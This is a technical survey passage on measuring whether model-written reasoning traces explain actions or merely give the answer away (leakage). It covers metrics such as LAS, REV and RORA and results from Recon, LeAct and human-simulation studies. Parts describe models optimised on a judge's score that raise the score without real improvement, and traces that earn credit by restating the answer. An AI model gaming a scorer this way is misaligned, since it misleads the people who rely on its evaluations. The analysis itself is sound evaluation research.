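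The planner also corrects for vague aims. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. "Put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster without tipping it" both fit. The planner samples many low-effort ways of meeting the vaguer aim and counts how many happen to keep the mug upright. If only one in 50 does, the upright movement would be unlikely under the vaguer aim, and the stricter aim gains a factor of 50. If nine in ten do, it gains only a factor of 1.1. The same reasoning favours "I like orange juice" over "I'm thirsty".

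Taken alone, this correction would favour the most specific explanation, that the person meant to make exactly this movement, which is the equivalent of "I will order orange juice". Zandonati and colleagues can counter this by including a preference for short programs in $p(E)$. The program also has to produce sensible goals in a new kitchen, where a copy of the old movement would be useless. The planner's scores go back to the proposing model over several rounds, with notes on which goals or conditions failed, so that the model can repair its candidates.

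With new objects and layouts, the method succeeded more often than systems in which a similar model planned directly from the demonstrations, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. It needs a planner that can generate the alternatives. The planner used covers only picking things up, moving them and putting them down, and no comparable planner exists for what a prime minister might say. The method also assumes that the demonstrator was acting fairly sensibly.

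Because the researchers set the tasks, they know what each demonstrator was trying to do. They can check whether the inferred program matches that aim, and they report this separately from whether the robot succeeds. If the largest utensils happened to be the darkest, for example, a robot could put them all in the pot in the right order after wrongly inferring that the person was sorting by colour rather than size.

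## When the trace gives the action away

In the cafe example, "I will order orange juice" had the highest forward delta of any trace but gave no reason for the order. Researchers call it leakage when a trace reveals the action instead of a reason for it. Every score that depends on recovering the action is vulnerable to leakage.

### From a copy to a plan

Copying is the extreme case of a trace giving the action away. In the invented exchange about the hospital, where the prime minister hit back at the MP over her party's vote against the money, a trace could reveal all of the reply or only part of it.

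| Kind of trace | Example | Left for the action model to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | "I'll say her party voted against the money for that hospital, and perhaps she would like to explain that to her constituents." | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | "I'll point out that her side opposed the funding and suggest she tell local voters why." | The wording |
| Specific plan | "I'll bring up her party's vote on the hospital money and put her on the spot." | The wording, and how to put her on the spot |
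| General plan | "I'll attack instead of defending." | What to attack her over |
| Reason | "I'm tired of taking the blame from people who opposed the money." | Whether to say so, and how |

Even the reason reveals something about the action, because it mentions the opposition to the money. Reasons and leaks therefore can't be cleanly separated.

Scoring traces by reconstruction favours plans over reasons. In an earlier example, a reply involved ten choices and a model got each one right one time in four. A plan that settles six of those choices makes the right reply $4^6 = 4{,}096$ times more probable, while a reason that raises the model's chances on three of them from a quarter to a half makes it only $2^3 = 8$ times more probable.

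It is easy to detect when a trace copies the action, but harder when it only plans it. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how one model's reasoning helps another, uses a program to search competition mathematics traces for the correct number. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, a judge model looks for where the complete answer first appears. For the puzzles, a judge also records which cells of the solution each part of the trace gives away. That works because the solution has a known set of cells, which a prime minister's reply does not have.

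### Early corrections for leakage

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies models that explain their own answers to multiple-choice questions. A second model, the simulator, predicts the first model's answer from the question alone, and then from the question and the explanation. The improvement in the simulator's accuracy measures how useful the explanation is. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone.

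For each group, leaking ($k=1$) and not leaking ($k=0$), they average the improvement:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[y_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbb{1}[y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac12\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the question, $e_i$ the explanation, $y_i$ the first model's answer and $n_k$ the size of the group. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the simulator predicts $y_i$ correctly from the inputs after the bar, and 0 otherwise.

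Suppose that 800 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 35 points, while the other 200 lower it by 2. The plain average is $0.8 \times 35 - 0.2 \times 2 = 27.6$ points. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is $(35 - 2)/2 = 16.5$ points. It is still positive only because the leaking explanations raise accuracy.

Hase and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they don't think leaking makes an explanation bad. By their measure, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. These rates are less surprising given that an explanation can leak without stating the action. "I like orange juice" would count as leaking, as "I will order orange juice" would, because it is enough by itself for a simulator to guess the order.

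The simulator also missed some leaks. When three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 examples, they could tell the answer from the explanation alone in 428 cases, and the simulator could not in 87 of those. Ratings by paid volunteers did not guard against leaks either, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

Later researchers disagreed about how to score an explanation that only states the answer. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) requires a good measure of consistency between explanation and answer to give its highest score to the answer itself, because nothing is more consistent with an answer than the same answer. That requirement is fair for a measure of consistency, but it means that a text can get the highest score without explaining anything.

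Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, wanted the opposite. They turn the question and answer into a plain sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", and measure how much the explanation adds to it:

$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b),$$

where $b$ is the plain sentence, $r$ the explanation, and $g$ and $g'$ are models trained to predict the answer with and without the explanation. An explanation that only restates the question and answer should score about zero. On a set of commonsense questions, such restatements scored low on REV and high on leakage-adjusted simulatability.

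But the plain sentence already contains the answer, and *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that if $g'$ can always read the answer off it, no explanation can add anything. *RORA* instead trains the scoring model to ignore the giveaway. A small model first finds the words that predict the answer without any reasoning. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, leaving the rest mostly unchanged. The scoring model then trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them. The score is how much the explanation still improves the scoring model's prediction.

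The test used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The relevant facts are that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The three measures use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts, then the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
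| Question and answer as one sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation leaked, so there were no non-leaking explanations to average. REV scored the bare answer highest. RORA scored the facts well above the bare answer, and its score for the facts hardly changed when Jiang and colleagues added the answer to them.

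RORA rewrites a trace's giveaway words to fit each possible answer, so it needs a list of those answers. That is easy when the answers are "true" and "false", but nobody can list everything Tony Blair might have said. RORA also works best when the leak is in a few words that a model can replace, but the whole of a trace like "I'll bring up her party's vote on the hospital money" gives the action away.

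### What researchers do now

The old problem persists. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) used language models as simulators to test explanations of text classifiers. When the researchers anonymised the task to stop the simulators from relying on what they already knew about it, a baseline that only named the predicted class beat every explanation method.

One way round this is to test the explanation on a different question. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the input and ask a simulator to predict the model's new answer from its original reasoning. A second simulator sees the original answer but not the reasoning. The reasoning counts as helpful only if the first simulator is right and the second is wrong, so a trace that only states the original answer doesn't count. The method requires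 running the model again on the changed input, so it can't be used for most of the people in the Berkeley data.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies traces that a model writes after seeing the answer, as in Recon. It uses three measures: how many words the trace shares with the answer, how much easier the trace makes the answer to predict, and how much the trace changes when researchers swap the answer in the prompt for another. The second is close to what Recon and LeAct calculate, but here a more predictable answer counts against the trace. The proposed remedy is to have the model write an abstract skeleton of the reasoning and then fill it in. According to the paper, even the length of a skeleton can carry information about the answer.

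### A reason or a plan?

Recon's controls are simpler. It forbids the trace to quote or allude to the reply and, in training, penalises the trace for repeating it. Zhu and colleagues instruct the judge that decides on the penalty to count paraphrases as matches, so it should catch the first two rows of the hospital table, but it would probably not penalise the plans.

Recon-Select has no such penalty and relies only on the prompt's rule against giving the action away. If one trace in ten breaks that rule and such a trace always scores best, backward synthesis would use such a trace 10% of the time. Recon-Select, which picks from four traces, would use one $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ of the time.

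The prompt also calls for something close to a leak. It instructs the model to arrive at an intent, with "what to say, why, and how" as examples. Only the "why" is a reason. The "what" is nearly the same as what the intent score measures, and the "how" overlaps with the style score. A trace that follows the instructions therefore ends with a summary of what the judge will score.

There is still a good case for including the plan, because people often decide what to say before they say it, and that decision helps produce the reply. If the prime minister thought "I'll go for her party's vote", a faithful trace ought to contain that thought. Finding the right plan can also take some understanding of the speaker. In the parliamentary example where backward synthesis wrongly produced a defensive rationale, the trained model's trace correctly showed the prime minister attacking.

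But a plan doesn't explain much. Nearly every deliberate remark follows an intention to make it, so "because he meant to" fits almost any of them. We want to know why he planned an attack rather than an apology. Including the plan also makes the reason harder to score. The customer in the cafe could reach "I'll have the orange juice" because she likes it, because she has a cold coming on, or because her friend ordered one. Once the action model has read that plan, it will order juice whichever reason came before it, so a false reason can score as well as the true one.

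So a stated plan may be a genuine part of the reasoning, but a trace that contains one can score well whatever the rest of it is like. A simple check would be to cut each trace off just before the plan and reconstruct the reply from what is left. A large drop in scores would show that the high scores had depended on the plans. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a check.

### Copied numbers in poker

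LeAct does not give the trace-writing model the solver's exact probabilities. It provides a verbal summary, such as "Fold often; call sometimes; raise never", and instructs the model to explain the play without quoting probabilities.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether copied numbers explained the high scores. They searched hundreds of thousands of candidate traces from two versions of Leduc, a small poker game, for any of the solver's probabilities for that hand, to three decimal places. Most traces contained none. Among traces with a positive delta, those without copied numbers had the higher average delta in both versions, so the high scores weren't simply a result of quoting the solver.

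The search would catch "fold 0.376" but miss "fold a bit more than a third of the time". It also can't catch a trace that repeats the verbal summary. Yang and colleagues' example of a good trace gives real reasons, such as the player's card not matching the one on the table, but it then concludes that the player should "lean toward folding, mix in calls, and rarely raise", which restates the summary in slightly different words. They report that a trace with only the restatement gets little or no credit, but they offer this as an illustration and give no figures.

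Hiding the solver's numbers from the writer didn't always keep them out of the traces, either. In one experiment, the student trained on its own predicted probabilities instead of the solver's. Yang and colleagues found that 93.6% of its backward-written traces repeated the solver's policy verbatim, although the writer had seen only the summary. Earlier training had already brought the model close to the solver's play, so it could supply the numbers itself. The experiment changed what the student learned to output after the trace, not how the model wrote it, so one would expect similar copying in the first round of the standard version. This seems to conflict with the search, where most traces had no copied numbers, although the search covered second-round candidates.

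### What gains on new cases rule out

The best reply to all this is that a trace that gives the action away helps only with its own case. "I will order orange juice" predicts Tuesday's order perfectly but doesn't help predict a choice at next week's breakfast buffet. In Recon's final test, each old trace appears in the prompt next to the reply it was written for, so a trace that repeats the reply gives the action model no new information. Likewise, the solver's probabilities for one poker hand don't help with a different hand. Both methods beat their baselines on new cases, which copying alone can't explain.

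Leaks may even make those gains harder to achieve. If they do the kind of damage Lee and colleagues found in mathematics, the useful traces have to offset it.

The reply doesn't establish how many of the chosen traces are giveaways. A third of them could be worthless, and the rest could account for the whole gain. The reply is also much stronger against traces that copy the action than against traces that state a plan, because plans can carry over to new cases. If the examples all end in a definite plan, the action model may learn to settle on a plan before responding, which could improve its responses even if every reason in the examples were wrong.

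Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that the gain doesn't come only from format. When they used one person's examples to predict another person on the court data, Recon-Select's advantage disappeared. But plans can also be specific to a person. If a prime minister usually answers criticism by attacking the other side's record, a model can copy that habit without capturing the reason for it.

Scoring each trace on a different reply by the same person would be a stricter test. Ryan and colleagues did something similar with chatbot preferences, keeping the explanations that best predicted a person's other choices. Under this test, copying the original reply into the trace would gain nothing, and stating a plan would earn credit only if the person tended to act that way. The score would be noisier, though, because even a true reason for one reply may have no bearing on another.

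## Results when predicting what a person will say next

Recon's final test uses new replies, but it compares ways of writing traces and doesn't score individual ones. Zhu and colleagues set aside about 512 turns from each of eight people: the Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and William Brennan, the prime ministers Tony Blair and David Cameron, the podcast hosts Lex Fridman and Tim Ferriss, and two Reddit users who comment on strangers' personal disputes. For each turn, the action model made one prediction with ordinary backward traces and another with traces that Recon-Select picked. The judge, Gemini, then chose the prediction closer to the real reply or declared a tie.

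When Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote both the traces and the predictions, Recon-Select won 54.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote both, Recon-Select won 53.5%.

### The size of the gain

The win rate leaves out ties, which made up about half of the comparisons. A tie could mean that both predictions were close to the real reply or that both missed it. With Qwen3-8B, Recon-Select won 1,133 of about 4,085 comparisons, backward synthesis won 938, and the rest were ties. At those rates, Recon-Select's traces would lead to the better prediction on about 28 of 100 new turns and the worse one on about 23, a net gain of about five. Recon-Select makes nine model calls per stored turn, compared with one for backward synthesis.

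The gain is probably real, because a fair coin would rarely split 2,071 tosses this unevenly. The usual 95% interval runs from 52.6% to 56.9%, but it assumes that the comparisons are independent. A single Supreme Court hearing can supply dozens or even hundreds of turns, and the 512 test turns for one justice may come from twenty hearings or fewer. If Recon-Select happens to suit one hearing, it may win many of that hearing's turns, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

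A win rate also doesn't measure how good the predictions were. Suppose Blair attacked the opposition's record on schools, and one prediction praises teachers while the other vaguely blames the previous government. The vague attack would win, even though Blair said neither.

The table gives Recon's results against backward synthesis. The last column is wins minus losses per 100 test turns, counting ties as zero.

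| Method | Trace writer | Predicting model | People | Win rate | Net wins per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | All eight | 54.7% | 5 |
| Selection | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | All eight | 53.5% | 3 |
| Selection | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-8B | All eight | 52.4% | 3 |
| Selection | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-mini | All eight | 51.3% | 1 |
| End-to-end training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | All eight | 38.4% | −15 |
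| Selection | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Prime ministers | 59.4% | 12 |
| Training on the score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Prime ministers | 70.0% | 27 |
| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Prime ministers | 54.4% | 5 |
| Training on the score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Prime ministers | 56.4% | 8 |
| Selection | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Prime ministers | 53.1% | 4 |
| Training on the score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Prime ministers | 50.0% | 0 |
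| Selection | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Prime ministers | 49.8% | 0 |
| Training on the score | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Prime ministers | 52.6% | 3 |

### Who became easier to predict

Most of the gain comes from the two Supreme Court justices. With Qwen3-8B, Recon-Select won 61.3% of the decided comparisons on the justices, 55.1% on the Reddit users, 53.1% on the prime ministers and 50.3% on the podcast hosts. The justices made up a quarter of the test turns but accounted for 103 of the 195 net wins. Without them, the win rate is 52.9%. Among individual speakers, only Scalia, Brennan and one of the Reddit users show a gain too large to attribute to chance, and for Lex Fridman the ordinary traces did slightly better.

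GPT-5-mini's results are similar, with 56.7% on the justices and 49.3% on the podcast hosts, so the method's benefit for judges but not podcasters probably isn't specific to Qwen3-8B.

One possible reason is that the justices speak briefly, averaging 15 to 18 words a turn. If a trace gets the point of such a short question right, little else remains to predict. But the Reddit user who showed a clear gain averages over 200 words, the longest of the eight, so length can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues report that the gains are spread across style, intent and values, so the chosen traces probably do more than help the model copy how someone talks.

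### Checking the judge

Gemini had also scored the candidate traces, so Recon-Select may have favoured traces that lead to replies Gemini rates highly. To check this, Zhu and colleagues had a model from another family judge the same predictions. The win rate fell from 54.7% to 52.1%, with an interval from 50.4% to 53.9%. This interval is narrower than Gemini's, so the second judge must have declared fewer ties. The interval's width suggests about 3,100 decided comparisons. On that estimate, wins exceeded losses by about three per 100 turns, and the gain would be close to zero at the lower end of the interval.

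The human raters were more favourable. They read 100 pairs of predictions, 25 from each setting, with the previous six turns of the conversation, and preferred Recon-Select's in 60.7%. This figure must leave out ties, because 60.7% of 100 pairs is not a whole number. Even if the raters had picked a winner in 90 pairs, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so the human figure is compatible with either judge's result.

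On the same pairs, the raters and Gemini agreed 77% of the time about whether one prediction won, the other won or neither did. Cohen's kappa was 0.623, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That makes Gemini a rough judge of a difference of five turns in 100. But random mistakes would only pull the win rate towards 50%, so they can't have created the gain and may have hidden some of it. A preference shared by the judge and the method could have created it, which is why the drop with the other judge matters.

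### Checking what the traces add

Zhu and colleagues also used the court data to test whether the traces contain information specific to a person. When Qwen3-8B predicted one justice's questions from the other justice's past cases and traces, Recon-Select's win rate fell from 61.3% to 49.0%. This suggests that the traces do contain such information, because traces that were merely better written should have helped predict either justice's questions.

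That test changes several things at once, though. Scalia's turns date from 2007 to 2015 and Brennan's from 1969 to 1976, so the model received another justice's replies and traces, from different cases and a different era. With such unsuitable examples, the quality of the traces may not matter. A cleaner test would keep Scalia's own past questions but pair each with a trace written for a different one.

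Another control removes the traces and gives the action model only the past contexts and replies. On the court data, Recon-Select beat this baseline in 62.7% of decided comparisons and backward synthesis in 61.3%, which suggests that ordinary backward traces barely help there. If win rates combine as they do in chess ratings, backward synthesis would beat having no traces in only about 51.5% of comparisons. The margins of error are several points wide, so the true figure could easily be 47% or 56%. Still, anyone who routinely adds backward traces to examples should probably check whether they help.

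Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of candidate traces on the court data. The win rate was 56.8% when choosing between two traces, 61.3% with four and 60.3% with eight. The 61.3% comes from only 457 decided comparisons, so these differences could all be chance. Eight traces may also have done no better than four because the score is too noisy to pick out the best of eight, or because the model keeps writing versions of the same few traces.

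### When a different model reads the traces

A trace might score well only because it suits the model that reconstructed the reply from it. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B make predictions with traces that GPT-5-mini had written and selected, and vice versa. Qwen3-8B did better with GPT-5-mini's selected traces than with its ordinary ones, with a win rate of 52.4%. GPT-5-mini's win rate with Qwen3-8B's traces, calculated from the counts for each person, was 51.3%, which isn't clearly above 50%.

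Zhu and colleagues conclude that traces transfer from the stronger model to the weaker one but not the other way. They suggest that GPT-5-mini already predicts well from the context alone and has less to learn from a weaker model's traces. But the two results differ by only about a point, which is well within chance. A safer conclusion is that the gain shrinks when a different model reads the traces. Some of the original gain probably came from traces that suited their own model.

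Even the clearer transfer result is uneven. For the two prime ministers together, Qwen3-8B made the better prediction with GPT-5-mini's selected traces in only 47.7% of decided comparisons.

### Training the writer on the score

In the Recon-GRPO experiments on the prime ministers, four models each wrote traces, and Qwen3-8B made all the predictions. The smallest writer, Qwen3-4B, improved by far the most. After training, its traces won 70.0% of decided comparisons, a net gain of about 27 turns in 100.

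The 70.0% win rate is against traces from backward synthesis, evidently written by the same model before training, since Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger models' small gains to the quality of their ordinary traces. It therefore shows that training made a weak model's traces much better, but not that the trained Qwen3-4B writes better traces than Qwen3-14B does without training. Someone who wanted to simulate a prime minister would need that comparison, and win rates against different baselines can't provide it.

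The other models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B reached 56.4% after training, compared with 54.4% when Recon-Select chose among its traces. That difference could be due to chance. Qwen3-14B reached 52.6%, which isn't clearly above 50%.

Training did not improve Qwen3-8B, which had a win rate of 50.0%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B can easily follow its own traces, so all four in a group earn similar scores and give little signal for training. GRPO would then mostly be training on the judge's errors. Qwen3-4B's success suggests that belonging to the same family as the reader isn't the problem. Alternatively, there may have been little to gain, since selection hardly helped Qwen3-8B with the prime ministers either.

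The published comparison of writers appears to contain a copying error. Its row for selection with Qwen3-8B gives a win rate of 56.2% over 356 decided comparisons for Cameron and 52.2% over 345 for Blair, which are exactly GPT-5-mini's figures from the main experiment. Qwen3-8B's own figures there are 54.5% over 303 and 51.7% over 300. The 54.2% that Zhu and colleagues quote for Qwen3-8B on the prime ministers is therefore GPT-5-mini's result, and the right number is 53.1%. The correction is small, but it means Qwen3-8B's win rate is no longer clearly above 50%.

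### Training on the reply alone

End-to-end training, which hides the real reply from the model writing the traces, had the worst result in the table. Qwen3-8B reads only the context, writes its thinking and then a reply, and is rewarded for how closely the reply matches the real one. The trained model then writes traces for the old cases. When used as examples, these traces won only 38.4% of decided comparisons with backward synthesis.

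This may seem surprising, since thinking written from the context alone doesn't use hindsight and so should be closer to genuine reasoning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the reply doesn't produce useful traces, because the reward doesn't depend on what the thinking contains. They may be right, but there is also a simpler explanation.

In the invented exchange about the hospital, a model that has read only the question might produce a plan to show sympathy and then quote the waiting-list figures. The program stores this plan with the prime minister's real reply, which is an attack. The action model is instructed to study how each reply follows from the thinking before it, but from eight examples like this it would learn that the two have little to do with each other.

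Rejection sampling would have discarded a trace that did not lead to the real reply, but the end-to-end traces went into the examples either way.

This would explain why end-to-end traces had their lowest win rate, 24.0%, in court, where a justice may ask almost anything. A prime minister has to respond to the question, so thinking written from the question alone is more likely to fit, and the win rate was 48.4%. It explains the Reddit result less well, because users there also respond to a specific post, yet the win rate was only 31.6%.

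The end-to-end traces may have made poor examples because their replies didn't match the real ones, or because the thinking itself was poor. Scoring the traces by reconstruction would show which explanation is right. If the traces whose replies happened to match the real ones made good examples, the problem would be the mismatch, and otherwise it would be the thinking.

### What training on a judge's score does to a simulator

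Recon's test uses only the end-to-end model's traces, not its own predictions, so the low win rate isn't evidence that end-to-end training makes a model worse at predicting people. Wu and colleagues directly tested whether such training makes predictions worse in HumanLM, their system for simulating users. They scored replies from 0 to 100 on six collections of real writing, including book reviews, emails and news comments, and averaged the results.

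| Training of Qwen3-8B | Thinks before replying? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 9.5 |
| None | Yes | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | No | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuning on real replies with synthesised thoughts | Yes | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on the judge's score | No | 10.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the judge's score | Yes | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | Yes | 13.2 |

All the scores are low, which suggests the task is hard. Fine-tuning on real replies made the model worse, apparently because it picked up the users' tone but often took the opposite side. Adding thoughts that GPT-5-mini wrote by working backwards from the replies recovered most of the loss, but the model still scored below its level before fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped a little, and about as much with thinking as without.

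Wu and colleagues think that ordinary reinforcement learning gains so little because a single score for the whole reply is too vague. Suppose the real reply is sympathetic to the victims of a fire, critical of the government and sarcastic. An attempt that gets only the sympathy right scores about the same as one that gets only the sarcasm right, so the score doesn't show which part of either attempt to encourage. HumanLM also has the model state one aspect of the person's state of mind, chosen from belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and way of communicating, and the judge scores that statement directly against the real reply. HumanLM therefore rewards the content of the thinking, as Recon does, but it doesn't show the model the reply first or reconstruct anything.

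A study with people gives some reason to distrust the judge's scores for ordinary reinforcement learning. Each of 111 participants wrote a reply to a Reddit post, then compared it with three simulated replies. Of these participants, 41.4% found HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own, 30.6% chose the untrained model's, and 27.9% chose that of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The last two figures differ by only three people. But the judge had scored the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning about a quarter higher than the untrained one, and participants did not choose its replies more often.

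*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that training a model on a judge's score for its next turn in a conversation kept raising the score but made the model give real replies a lower probability than before. People asked to pick the more human of a real and a simulated reply also chose the simulated one less often than before. Letting the model think first made this worse.

The alternative that the researchers tried uses no judge. It rewards thinking by how probable it makes the reply that the person really gave. In the version that *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses for comparison, the reward for a trace $\hat r$ is

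$$\frac{1}{|a^*|}\log p(a^* \mid c, \hat r),$$

where $|a^*|$ is the number of tokens in the real reply and $c$ includes the person's history. This is the first term of LeAct's forward delta, averaged over the words of a reply instead of applied to a poker move. With this reward, the model improved both on the probability of real replies and with the human judges, and thinking helped.

Recon-GRPO has the same risk, because Gemini supplied both its training reward and the final verdicts. The risk is smaller because the reward comes from reconstructing old replies while the comparison uses new ones, and because the model that writes the final prediction was not trained on the judge's preferences. But the other judge's 52.1% is for selection, so the 70.0% for the trained Qwen3-4B needs a separate check.

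### What people's own thoughts are worth

All of these experiments use thoughts that a model made up, but Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected real ones for *ThoughtTrace*. They had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 language models about tasks they chose, and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. In one conversation, someone asks for help preparing for a trip, and their notes show that they are anxious and have little experience of going abroad. The assistant replies with a checklist. The traveller notes that it is generic and leaves out the conference that the trip is for, but doesn't complain in the next message and only asks for a structured breakdown.

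Jin and colleagues then had three strong models of early 2026 predict people's next messages, with and without the notes so far. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for similarity in meaning. The average rose from 21.6 without the notes to 30.6 with them. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 21.3 to 35.5, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained six or seven points each. Real thoughts therefore help more than Recon's results would suggest, although the two experiments measure different things. Jin and colleagues supply thoughts from the conversation in progress, which show what the person wants now, whereas Recon's traces come from old conversations and can show only how the person tends to think.

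Even 30.6 is a low score, since 25 means only a vague or incidental connection to the real message and 50 means a partial match that misses the core. People's next messages are still hard to predict for a model that can read their notes.

The gain also depends on which thoughts Jin and colleagues used. A model rated every thought from 1 to 5, and they kept only test cases with thoughts rated 4 or 5, those that added something the conversation didn't already show. This is reasonable for measuring how much an informative thought helps, but the average thought would help less, since nearly three-quarters of people's reactions were simple approval, such as "Perfect".

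Some notes also nearly reveal the next message. One participant noted that an answer was clearer now but that they would like specific hotels within their budget, which makes the next message easy to guess. The same overlap between reasons and plans makes synthesised traces hard to score, but here the person really had the thought. Most notes reveal less. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's next messages scored 2.00 for how fully they covered the notes on the previous answer, which Jin and colleagues describe as minimal overlap.

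Jin and colleagues had people's real reasons on record, so they could also test something close to backward synthesis. They gave the three models a conversation up to and including a person's message and asked for the reason behind that message. A different model compared each guess with the person's own note, again scoring it from 1 to 5. The guesses averaged 2.93, where a 3 means that a guess captures part of the reason but not its core. The models averaged 2.54 when they guessed people's reactions to an answer, a task in which they also saw the person's next message if there was one.

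The 2.93 is poor compared with the 3.22 that Jin and colleagues reported for how much of the noted reason was already in the message. The two scales differ slightly, since one measures a match and the other coverage. But when three of the best models available read a message and guessed the reason for it, they seem to have recovered no more of the reason than the message had already given. The models wrote only one sentence each, and a longer trace might have done better. Recon's way of choosing among several candidates might also have helped.

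The notes aren't a perfect record of what caused the messages. People could give a reason for a message only after deciding to send it, so some reasons may be small rationalisations. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that writing thoughts down may change them, and that people can report only what they are conscious of. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, wouldn't have mentioned in such notes that the position of the stockings influenced their choice.

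Having the models also predict the next message from thoughts guessed by another model would have connected this experiment with Recon's. Comparing those predictions with the ones made from real thoughts would have shown how much worse the models predict when the reasons are synthesised.

### Ordinary thinking and structured thinking

Having a model think for longer before it predicts someone's behaviour makes almost no difference by itself, according to the tests behind *OmniSimulator*, a system that imitates users of a short-video platform. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3 on predicting the behaviour of 200 real users, including whether they would like a video, how long they would watch it and what they would write to customer service. The largest, Qwen3-8B, scored 30.82 with its thinking mode off and 30.77 with it on. For the other three, the two modes differed by about a point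 or less. The researchers read the models' thoughts and found generic justifications and guesses, with little attempt to work out the user's state of mind.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on traces from a larger teacher model. Each trace follows five fixed steps. The model describes the user's lasting characteristics, then their present state, such as recent interests, tiredness and mood. It considers whether the video suits that state, judges whether people make this sort of choice deliberately or more or less at random, and states a decision. The table compares this training with other kinds.

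| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score | Score on written messages |
|---|---|---|
| None, thinking off | 30.82 | 40.61 |
| Real behaviour only, without traces | 31.62 | 41.38 |
| Teacher's free-form thinking | 34.34 | 44.48 |
| Backward rationales, as in Lu and colleagues' shopping study | 37.85 | 42.30 |
| Five-step traces, unfiltered | 37.44 | 47.52 |
| Five-step traces, filtered | 41.40 | 52.51 |

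Training on the behaviour alone used the same examples as the last row and gained less than a point, so the improvement comes from the traces. The backward rationales had a good average score, but on written messages, the task closest to Recon's, they gained less than a point over training without traces. The five steps and the filter each account for some of the difference, although *OmniSimulator* reports that it doesn't fully separate their effects.

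Removing only the step on the user's present state from the traces for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, lowered its score on yes-or-no actions such as likes from 28.80 to 19.65, below the 21.78 it reached with free-form thinking. Removing only the step on whether the choice is deliberate or random lowered the score to 23.42. That step allows for traces in which the user had no particular reason, which backward synthesis hardly ever produces.

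The teacher saw a different amount of the answer in each type of task. For yes-or-no actions, it reasoned without knowing what the user had done, and the researchers kept only the traces that reached the right answer. For viewing times, it was given a rough range. For written messages, it was given the message itself and had to reason towards it, which the researchers accept risks producing rationalisations. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much harm hindsight did, because the amount of hindsight varied with the type of task.

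For yes-or-no actions, they also differed from Recon in how they chose among traces that reached the right answer. They kept the trace whose words had the highest probability under the teacher. Because the teacher was not given the answer, this favours thoughts that are natural before the event. The importance weight also favours such thoughts through $p(z \mid x)$, which Recon's score leaves out.

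The researchers filtered out an example when none of the teacher's attempts matched what the user did, which happened mostly with difficult yes-or-no actions. If a user who usually skips cooking videos liked one because a friend had made it, that example would probably have been dropped, since the log doesn't mention the friend. The student model therefore learns mainly from behaviour that the log can explain, a limitation that an average score can hide.

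## Results when learning from game solvers, robots and finished texts

People are hard to learn from partly because the record contains only one reply for each situation. A poker solver is more convenient. It doesn't explain its answers, but it provides one for every situation in the game, so researchers can measure exactly how far a model's play falls short.

### How LeAct trains its student

Yang and colleagues call each situation a state, which in poker means the player's own cards, any shared cards and the bets so far. Their student, Qwen3-8B, can't write usable poker reasoning at first, so they fine-tune it on traces from stronger models, including Claude and GPT-5, in a step they call the cold start. LeAct therefore initially needs stronger language models, even though Yang and colleagues present it as a source of reasoning data that doesn't require them.

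Each round of the main loop then has four steps.

1. The student reads a state and a verbal summary of the solver's play, and writes eight traces explaining that play.
2. A program works out each trace's forward delta, meaning how much it raises the student's probability of the solver's action compared with the student's own reasoning.
3. The program keeps the two best traces for each state, or fewer if fewer than two have a positive delta.
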